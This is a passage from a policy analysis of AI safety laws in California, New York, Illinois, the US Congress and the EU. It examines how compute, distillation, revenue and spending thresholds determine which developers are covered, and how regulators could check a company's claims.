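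*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early decisions in implementing the law that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report takes its title from a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study on which the legislature based SB 53. Under that principle, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check their claims.

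*Trust but Verify* defends this division of work because companies have much of the technical expertise and because premature rules could entrench bad policy. It also calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. But trusting companies and verifying their claims works less well for coverage, because a company that decides it is exempt has usually made no claim for the state to check.

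### The November 2026 recommendations and the auditor laws

On 18 November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends much stronger rules. The proposals, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

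Standards for every company would make the 10^26 threshold less important, because developers below it would no longer be free of nearly all duties. Verification during training would also help with the staged example, because an outside verifier could record the rollouts as the model generated them, and nobody would have to reconstruct the total later from chip-hours. But the state would still have to decide which companies need a verifier. Requiring one for everyone who trains a model would burden thousands of small businesses and university groups, and exempting them would require another threshold.

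California has begun to regulate the people who might do this work. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity.

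An auditor from the registry could check a developer's compute calculation, including how it treats rollouts and merged models. But de Boer points out in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the laws do not yet subject any model to an audit. The registry need not be fully running until January 2029, though Newsom has ordered state agencies to move faster. For now, a developer that believes it is below 10^26 has little reason to pay an auditor to confirm it, unless customers or investors ask for proof.

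The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. On 7 December 2026, state senators introduced a package of bills that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) describes another proposal, the Assure Act, which would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. An auditor inside a company could see how it counted the compute for each new model, including those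 it had decided were exempt, but a company that had never accepted coverage might have no auditor.

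## New York and Illinois: a deleted distillation clause, registration and audits

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, it covered some models distilled from larger ones, even if training the smaller model took only a small fraction of 10^26 operations. On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment that removed this clause and replaced most of the act with California's wording. The amendment also created a register of large developers and an office that can write binding rules, neither of which California has. Illinois then passed a similar law that requires yearly independent audits.

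### What the clause covered

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if training the distilled model itself cost more than $5 million.

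The clause's $5 million threshold corresponded to far less computation than the main threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 chip that achieves 400 trillion operations a second, as Meta's did, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or one twenty-eighth of the main threshold. The same assumptions show how the clause would have treated three student models from earlier sections.

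| Student | Teacher's training compute | Cost of training the student | Covered by the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented student with 80 billion active parameters | 1.08 × 10^26 | $13 million | Yes, if it was about as capable as its teacher |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 × 10^25 | $3 million | No: the teacher was too small and the student too cheap |
| DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student | About 3.3 × 10^24, plus R1's later training | $1,100 for the distillation alone | No, for the same reasons |

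The $5 million floor was a late addition. A reader commenting on a post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz explained that without it, the bill might have affected a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on its own specialised models and then had an intern distil Llama 4 Behemoth for a couple of hundred dollars. The reader assumed that Behemoth was above 10^26, but it was at about half that according to the published figures, so it would not have counted as a teacher.

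Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* explains that the clause was meant to reach companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the outputs of larger ones. DeepSeek-V3 seems to fit the cost test, since its 2.788 million chip-hours come to $5.6 million at $2 an hour, though they come to $4.9 million at $1.75. But the clause would probably have missed DeepSeek, which would probably have struggled to find a teacher model above 10^26 operations when it trained V3 in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models that year, took 3.8 × 10^25.

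The act also placed its duties only on a "large developer", a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that made only distilled models at $5.6 million each would have needed eighteen of them to qualify. The clause would therefore mostly have affected companies already covered because they had trained a large model of their own. They would have had to write a safety protocol for their larger distilled models as well. Under the amended act, such a company is still covered if it has enough revenue, but it can release the distilled model without a report.

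### What a regulator would have had to prove

To show that a student was covered, the attorney general would have needed to identify its teacher and prove that the teacher exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. This would have been simplest when one company had trained both models, because its own records would show the link. If the student's developer had bought answers from a competitor, the competitor would hold the customer logs and the compute figure, and the student's developer would hold the training data. If the teacher was open-weight, there might be no logs, since anyone can run a downloaded model privately.

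Proving that the clause applied also meant proving that the training fit the definition of distillation, which covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model or its output to train a smaller one. A developer using on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, could have argued that this was reinforcement learning. The common practice of distilling several specialist models into one of the same size fell outside the definition because the student wasn't smaller. A model distilled from another student also fell outside it, because the teacher itself had to meet the compute and cost thresholds.

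The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". On the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of its teacher, which many people would call similar, but nobody would say that of the 1.5-billion-parameter student, which got well under half of R1's score. The act set no margin and named no tests, so a developer could have chosen the tests on which its student did worst.

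The student model's cost depended on what counted as its "final training run". A developer that distilled into an existing model could have counted only the distillation, which comes to about $1,100 for DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student. Adding the pretraining of the Qwen model that the student started from, at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, brings the cost to $4.9 million. As under SB 1047, the attorney general could have overturned a low figure only by showing that it was unreasonable.

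A developer could in good faith use any of these conditions to conclude that its model was not covered. The capability test was the weakest condition, but some of the others concerned facts that are easier to establish than the number of operations used in training. Engineers usually know whether they trained on another model's answers, and a company that keeps its training data still has those answers.

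### Why New York removed it

Hochul's stated objection was to the bill as a whole. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That is a fair description of the capability test, but neither she nor the legislature appears to have given a separate reason for dropping the clause.

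The way the two sides negotiated is probably a better explanation. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that the governor's draft replaced the legislature's text with language almost identical to California's SB 53. AI companies had urged her to bring the two laws closer together. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the final agreement used the California law as its base and added a few changes to strengthen it. SB 53 has no distillation clause, so the sponsors would have had to win theirs back. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the talks.

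The clause may briefly have been in force. The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed the amendment by 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March.

The rewrite made the compute test stricter in other ways. The December text did not specify whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted towards the 10^26 threshold, but the new definition, copied from California's, counts both. The rewrite also dropped the $100 million cost condition.

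Lawyers' summaries of these changes aren't always reliable. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says the March amendment removed an audit requirement and a section protecting whistleblowers, but the text Hochul signed in December contained neither. The legislature had already cut the audit duty in an earlier version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company that relied on a summary of the wrong version could misjudge its legal position even if its calculations were correct.

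### Registration in New York

The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office made that hire in September 2026. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and companies must register by 1 January 2027.

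The statement must give:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its head office and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- three people whom the government can contact.

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, so many public companies will have no owners to list.

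The statutory list does not include training compute, revenue or the names of the developer's models. The office may add to the list, because under the act the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It is unclear whether the form that opened in November has a field for compute.

The omission matters most for companies that do register. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. If developers had to list their models and the compute used for each, every large new model would require an update. If the statement contains only what the statute requires, a registered developer that decides its next model falls below 10^26 has nothing to amend.

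The office could close this gap with a rule. The act authorises it to adopt regulations and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", a power that no California agency has under SB 53. The office could require registered developers to report the compute used for every model above, say, 5 × 10^25 operations, and to state whether the figure includes rollouts. It could probably also issue a binding interpretation of which operations count. But it could not restore the distillation clause, because that would change the statute's definition of a frontier model.

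A rule requiring companies to explain why the act doesn't cover them would be harder to defend. The office can make rules to implement the act, but the act's duties fall on frontier developers, so a company that denied being one would argue that the office had no authority over it. The office might avoid this dispute by offering companies voluntary advance rulings on whether they are covered, which a company close to the threshold could want for its own protection.

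### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, groups it with California's and New York's laws because it imposes the same core duties. A large frontier developer in Illinois must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every year. From 1 January 2028, an independent outside auditor must audit the developer annually, which neither California nor New York requires.

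The developer is responsible for the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to challenge the developer on borderline questions, such as whether a model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.08 × 10^26 operations. An auditor chosen by the state, or paid from a common fund, would have less reason to be lenient.

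If an auditor asks the company for a list of its frontier models and then checks whether it followed its safety framework for each, the auditor will not examine any model the company left off the list. The auditor could find such a model by starting from the chip records instead.

In the staged example from the section on California, the developer counted 9 × 10^25 operations and left out the 1.8 × 10^25 that it used to generate rollouts. If its chips ran at 40% utilisation in training and 10% in generation, the operations it counted would account for only 56% of the chip-hours, and the auditor would ask about the rest. The developer might still have a legal argument for leaving the rollouts out, but somebody outside the company would know that it had done so.

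### A company that has classified itself out

Registration, filing and audits start only after a company has accepted that it is a large frontier developer. Suppose the developer in the staged example has $2 billion in revenue and no other model near the threshold. It decides that its total is 9 × 10^25, so it doesn't register in New York or file in Illinois, and in 2028 it doesn't hire an auditor. An auditor would be the person most likely to notice the missing rollouts, but none ever sees the chip records.

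If the New York office finds out, it can, after notice and a hearing, charge the company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or correct a false one, plus the fees it should have paid. A year's delay would cost $365,000 before fees, less than 0.02% of this company's revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft federal bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day.

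The daily penalty has no exception for good-faith mistakes. It applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The company could argue that the penalty therefore applies to nobody, but a court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

The hearing may matter more than the penalty, because the office has to decide whether the company was covered before it can impose one. The two sides would therefore have to argue about the compute count without waiting for a lawsuit. But the act does not expressly let the office inspect training records, and the office would need some evidence before it could begin proceedings.

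The attorney general can sue for larger sums, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that released one model with no framework, transparency report or disclosure statement would face a maximum of $7 million if the court treated the three omissions as successive violations. The December text allowed ten times as much. It also let the attorney general ask a court for a declaration, which might have settled whether a model was covered without a dispute about penalties. The amended act mentions only penalties. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act in November 2026.

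These officials still need a reason to look at a company that has filed nothing. The act requires the office to accept reports of serious safety incidents from the public, and a report might concern an unregistered developer's model. But most such incidents involve death or injury, so the report would come very late. Employees could report a problem sooner, but the RAISE Act does not protect them, so they would have to rely on New York's general employment law for protection.

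Competitors have a small financial reason to help, because registered developers share the office's costs. If the office cost $6 million a year and the companies paid equal shares, adding a sixth company would reduce each share from $1.2 million to $1 million. A competitor might also have hired some of the engineers who ran the unregistered company's training.

New York's other advantage is that a large developer must file its statement before it develops a frontier model. In both New York and California, a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it "intends to use" enough compute, but California requires no filing based on that intention. New York's December text applied only to companies that had already trained a frontier model, although an earlier version had covered anyone who "sets out to train" one. Under the current text, a company that plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations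 should register before the run begins. If it stops at 9 × 10^25, the office can still ask what it had planned, though the company could reply that the unfinished model never met the definition.

The test may also cover the company that left its rollouts out of its compute total. It had planned the rollouts before training began, so if they count, it intended to use 1.08 × 10^26 operations, even if it sincerely believed that only 9 × 10^25 counted under the law.

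A company's plans would be useful evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to carry out an "applicability assessment" of whether their current training exceeds the threshold or is intended to. A company could probably keep that assessment confidential as legal advice if its lawyers wrote it. It would have a much weaker claim to withhold the training schedule, the budget and the chip reservations, because its engineers and accountants drew them up for ordinary business reasons.

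## Tests by company revenue and spending

A developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train can still avoid most duties in California, New York and Illinois if it and its affiliates had revenue of $500 million or less in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is easier to check than training compute, because companies already record it and accountants have rules for most of the hard cases. But revenue may have little to do with how capable a company's models are.

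### What the revenue test covers

The California code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, does not require the revenue to come from AI, so Google, Meta and Amazon would pass the test on advertising or retail sales alone. A Californian university with a teaching hospital could also pass, because it can take in well over $500 million a year. California, unlike New York, does not exempt accredited universities engaged in academic research, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If such a university trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would probably have the full set of duties.

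| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Yes: basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes: within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The same |
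| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois | No | Yes |

Suppose a research laboratory raises $4 billion. In 2026 it spends $1.5 billion on AI development, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns its first revenue, $20 million. The model used twice the threshold compute, but in 2027 the laboratory will not be a large frontier developer in any of the three states. If it uses the model only internally, it does not have to publish even the short report, because that duty begins when the model is released.

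Suppose a software company had revenue of $400 million in 2026 and controls a payroll business that had revenue of $200 million that year. The software company has spent $600 million on AI development since it was founded and has trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Because the two businesses had combined revenue of $600 million, the software company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, even though payroll software does not affect what its model can do.

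The answer is less clear if $150 million of the payroll business's sales were to the software company. Consolidated accounts leave out sales within a group, which would reduce the total to $450 million. Adding up each company's revenue still gives $600 million. The statutes refer to what the companies "collectively" had, which fits either method.

### Real companies near $500 million

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. It has not disclosed how much compute it uses, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a frontier developer. A developer can also exceed the revenue threshold because of its affiliates' sales. Elon Musk merged xAI, which makes the Grok models, with the social network X in March 2025, and X's sales alone were enough to put the combined business over the threshold.

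The 2025 revenue of Cursor, the maker of Composer 2, was close to the $500 million threshold and could have been above or below it. Cursor announced annualised revenue of more than $500 million in June and more than $1 billion in November. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than the year's actual total. For example, a company whose monthly revenue rises steadily from $5 million in January to $60 million in December ends the year with annualised revenue of $720 million, but has earned only $390 million. Cursor's 2026 revenue should be well above the threshold unless its sales fall by about half, so whether it has the full duties from January 2027 will depend on how much compute it uses to train its models.

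### Where a developer could dispute its revenue

Many developers sell access to their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Suppose a developer earns $350 million from direct sales, and customers pay another $210 million through a cloud company that keeps 30%. The developer's revenue is $560 million if it records the full price and $497 million if it records only its share. Under US accounting rules, a seller records the full price if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its share if it acts as another seller's agent. A developer could therefore fall below the threshold by rewriting its contract with the cloud company. The words "gross revenues" suggest that the full price counts, but the developer could argue that money it never had a right to keep was not its revenue.

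Joint ventures create a similar problem. Suppose a developer with $340 million of its own revenue owns half of a venture that had $300 million in revenue. The developer's total is $640 million if the venture is an affiliate, because the state laws count all of an affiliate's revenue, and $340 million if it isn't. The definition doesn't provide for counting half of the venture's revenue, which would give $490 million.

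Whether the venture is an affiliate depends on who controls it, and the state definitions don't specify how large a stake amounts to control. In US banking law, holding 25% of a company's voting shares counts as control. Securities regulators look instead at who has the power to direct management, whether through shares or a contract. If a large technology company holds 30% of a start-up's voting shares, its revenue would count under the banking test and could put the start-up far above $500 million. The start-up could still be far below that threshold under the securities test if the investor can't direct its management.

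Because the test uses the preceding year's revenue, it can delay coverage for up to a year, and it can also prolong coverage. A company that sells its main business in January, for example, remains a large frontier developer until the following January.

### What evidence a regulator could use

Listed companies publish audited accounts, so a regulator can usually determine their revenue without asking them. If a company's financial year differs from the calendar year, the regulator can often get the calendar-year figure by adding up the revenue from four quarterly reports. The regulator can also use the accounts to identify major subsidiaries and check whether the company records the full value of sales made through partners.

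Private companies in the United States don't have to publish accounts, and most AI start-ups are private. But their investors and lenders usually require accounts, and cloud companies keep records of what they sold and paid out. California may already have a company's total sales figure, because it taxes companies that operate in several states according to the share of their total sales made in California. Tax secrecy rules limit who else in the government can see the returns. These records exist whether or not the company thinks the AI law applies to it, and outsiders prepared some of them. Few such records exist for the number of tokens a model generated in reinforcement learning.

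### Earlier company tests in California and New York

The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening start-ups. A company below that amount would have had no duties as a developer. According to the committee's later analysis, the legislature had raised the figure to $500 million by September to answer the bill's opponents. It had also given every frontier developer the lighter duties in the table. These changes removed most of the duties of a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue and added some for one with $50 million.

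The July draft would also have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with poorly funded developers if he found that they could create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not have brought them under the law himself.

New York's December 2025 text instead used a test of $100 million in total spending on training frontier models. Morrison Foerster describes the switch to revenue as narrowing the law, and it does for the research laboratory, whose model would have cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. But the switch widens the law for a company with $2 billion in revenue and a single model that cost $90 million. The December text did not cover that company, and the amended law does if the model took more than 10^26 operations.

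### The case for regulating by research spending

The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Its sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. SB 1047's $100 million cost test, by contrast, applied to each model separately.

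They object to compute thresholds mainly because legislators would have to settle too many technical questions, including whether to count synthetic data and failed training runs. They also raise two harder questions. If a model keeps learning after release, much of the computation used to run it might count as training. If a covered model produces a better design, a developer could use that design to train an equally capable successor with less compute than the threshold. States might answer such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another with the same threshold.

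They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many copies of such a model working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A company-level test would cover the developer regardless of which model it used.

The largest benefit for coverage decisions is that a company would make one determination a year instead of one for each model. The law also would not need to define what counts as a new model, since the company could report at regular intervals on everything it was training or using. The developer in the staged example would gain nothing by leaving out its rollouts.

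A spending test has its own measurement problems. Suppose a company buys $2 billion of chips and uses them half the time for development and half the time to serve customers. If it counts the purchase when it pays, it has spent $1 billion on development in the first year. If it spreads the cost over five years, as it probably does in its accounts, the figure is $200 million a year. The company also has to decide how to divide the cost of engineers who work on both research and products.

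Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that companies might divide their spending among several legal entities, each below the threshold. They reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for well-known firms, but less so for a new one that regulators have never examined.

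The other objection, which they consider more serious, is that dangerous abilities may spread to models far behind the frontier, made by companies that spend much less. They accept that company-level rules might not be adequate in that case and say they have no very good answer, but they would still want those rules for the leading companies. They also consider a combined test, under which a law would apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spend more than a set amount.

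### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill now in Congress, takes this combined approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees.

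The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the compute threshold of 10^26, counting compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and creates three tiers of developer. Every developer above the threshold must publish reports on its models and report incidents. A "large" developer is one that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. It must publish a safety framework, register and hire an outside auditor each year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also engage a federally licensed verification organisation.

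The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, whether or not the accounts spread the cost of the chips over time. The company in the example would therefore reach $1 billion in the first year. But if it claimed that only 45% of the chips' time went to development, its total would be $900 million and it would not count as large. The regulator could determine the percentage from logs of the jobs that ran on the chips, so it might need the same records as in a dispute over compute.

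Companies would repeat the test on the first day of every month, which would remove most of the delay in the state laws. Once the act was fully in effect, a new company that spent $100 million a month from January would count as large on 1 November if it had enough revenue. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework.

A test that requires both high revenue and high spending can miss developers that spend heavily but earn little. The research laboratory has spent $1.5 billion but earned $20 million, so it would remain in the lowest tier until its revenue passed $50 million. A laboratory that trained powerful models only for its own research could stay in that tier indefinitely.

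The bill's definition of an affiliate refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary". A parent that owns a subsidiary directly has no intermediary, so under a literal reading the subsidiary's revenue would not count. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress could easily correct the wording. The definitions also don't explain "control".

Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. They would still have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The bill would also override closely related state laws, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. States could not then apply stricter rules on transparency, audits or incident reports to a laboratory with little revenue.

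### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 line

Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who described the bill as a translation of the earlier framework into legislative language.

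The table applies each company-level test to the two invented companies, both of which are above every compute threshold.

| Proposal or law | Company-level test | Research laboratory | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Revenue over $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Not covered | Covered |
| California's July 2025 proposal | Annual revenue over $100 million | Not covered | Covered |
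| New York's December 2025 text | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion spent on AI research in a year | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | AI-related revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion spent on AI research | Covered | Not covered |

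David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. He asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the threshold itself, since Meta used almost four times that much compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and the speed Meta achieved, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

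The argument for 10^25 is that a higher threshold misses capable models. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that the threshold might not cover some powerful models. Distillation and better algorithms have since made such gaps more likely. A threshold of 10^25 would also match the EU's.

The framework's company-level test addresses much of Sacks's objection, if the bill keeps it. A start-up that spends $14 million on a model would be exempt unless it also had more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar defence in August, saying that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted firms below a revenue or spending threshold (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

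Sacks's warning is more persuasive for established software companies. As they add AI to their products, more of them will pass $500 million in AI-related revenue, and training a model with more than 10^25 operations will become cheaper. The phrase "AI-related" would also be hard to apply. If a company with $3 billion in subscriptions adds an AI assistant to every plan at no extra charge, its AI-related revenue could be counted as almost nothing or as the full $3 billion.

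Safety advocates had different complaints. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. A lower compute threshold would bring more models under the bill, but if a developer chose its evaluator for leniency, the evaluator might do little to check them.

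## The European Union: mandatory notification above 10^25

A developer must notify the European Commission of each general-purpose model that it trains with more than 10^25 FLOP and offers in the European Union. New York and Illinois register companies instead of models. The EU's rules about which operations to count are also much more detailed than either state's. The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers of models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission can question a developer that believes its model is under the threshold.

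Most of the counting rules come from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts differently should expect to defend its method.

### Two thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose". Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

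The 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, while an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it took less than 10^23. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, who thought many readers had missed the exception for narrow models. The exception also matters at the 10^25 threshold, because the duty to notify applies only to general-purpose models. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a weather model would not have to notify, and the developer itself would decide that the exception applied.

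The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk because it could cause serious harm to public health, safety or society across the EU. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

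The law does not presume that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is exempt. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the leading models would meet the definition, and its developer would have the same duties. But under the current rules its compute would not trigger a notification, and the Commission has yet to specify which tests show that a model has high-impact capabilities. A developer in that position could easily conclude that it was exempt.

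### When the developer must notify

The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission from the day the model crosses the threshold, or from the day it becomes known that it will. Since the Commission expects an estimate of training compute before pretraining, the two weeks will often start before pretraining begins. They can also start after release, if a later round of training takes the model over the threshold.

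Article 52 of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list is more useful than New York's list of companies, because outsiders can see which of a company's models are missing.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A company can also stay outside the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. If it clearly forbids use in the EU and a customer still builds the model into a European product, the customer becomes the provider. A developer that only uses a model internally may still be a provider if that use is essential to a service it sells to others.

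### What counts towards 10^25

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't, but says that a complete list is not feasible. For an example near the threshold, suppose the model in the staged training run from the section on California had 30 billion active parameters instead of 300 billion, which would cut all the totals to a tenth. Suppose the developer also used a larger model, with 100 billion active parameters, to write 2 trillion tokens of private text for pretraining.

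| Work | Operations | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the private text, including any the developer discarded | 4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training on selected rollouts | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating all the rollouts | 1.8 × 10^24 | Very probably |
| Scoring the rollouts with a reward model | 3 × 10^23 | Unclear |
| Training the reward model | 1 × 10^23 | No |
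| A failed pretraining run whose parameters the developer discarded | 1 × 10^24 | No, if the developer only learned lessons from it |
| Safety tests | 5 × 10^22 | No |
| Training the larger model that wrote the text | 5 × 10^25 | No, if the developer used it for distillation |

The first four rows add up to 1.12 × 10^25, so the developer should notify the Commission and report 1.1 × 10^25. Without the rollouts, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, and the developer would have nothing to report.

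The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, but the case for counting the compute used for rollouts is stronger than under California's statute. Rollouts are text that the developer generates privately and then trains on, so the Commission's rule on private synthetic data seems to cover them. That rule also counts samples that are later discarded. A developer could argue that the rule covers only datasets prepared in advance, but it would still have to explain why the rollouts had not contributed to the model's capabilities.

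It is less clear whether the compute used for scoring counts. The guidelines exempt the compute used to train a reward model but do not mention the compute used to run one. The general rule suggests including it, since the scores shaped the model being trained. In this example, including it would only raise the total to 1.15 × 10^25.

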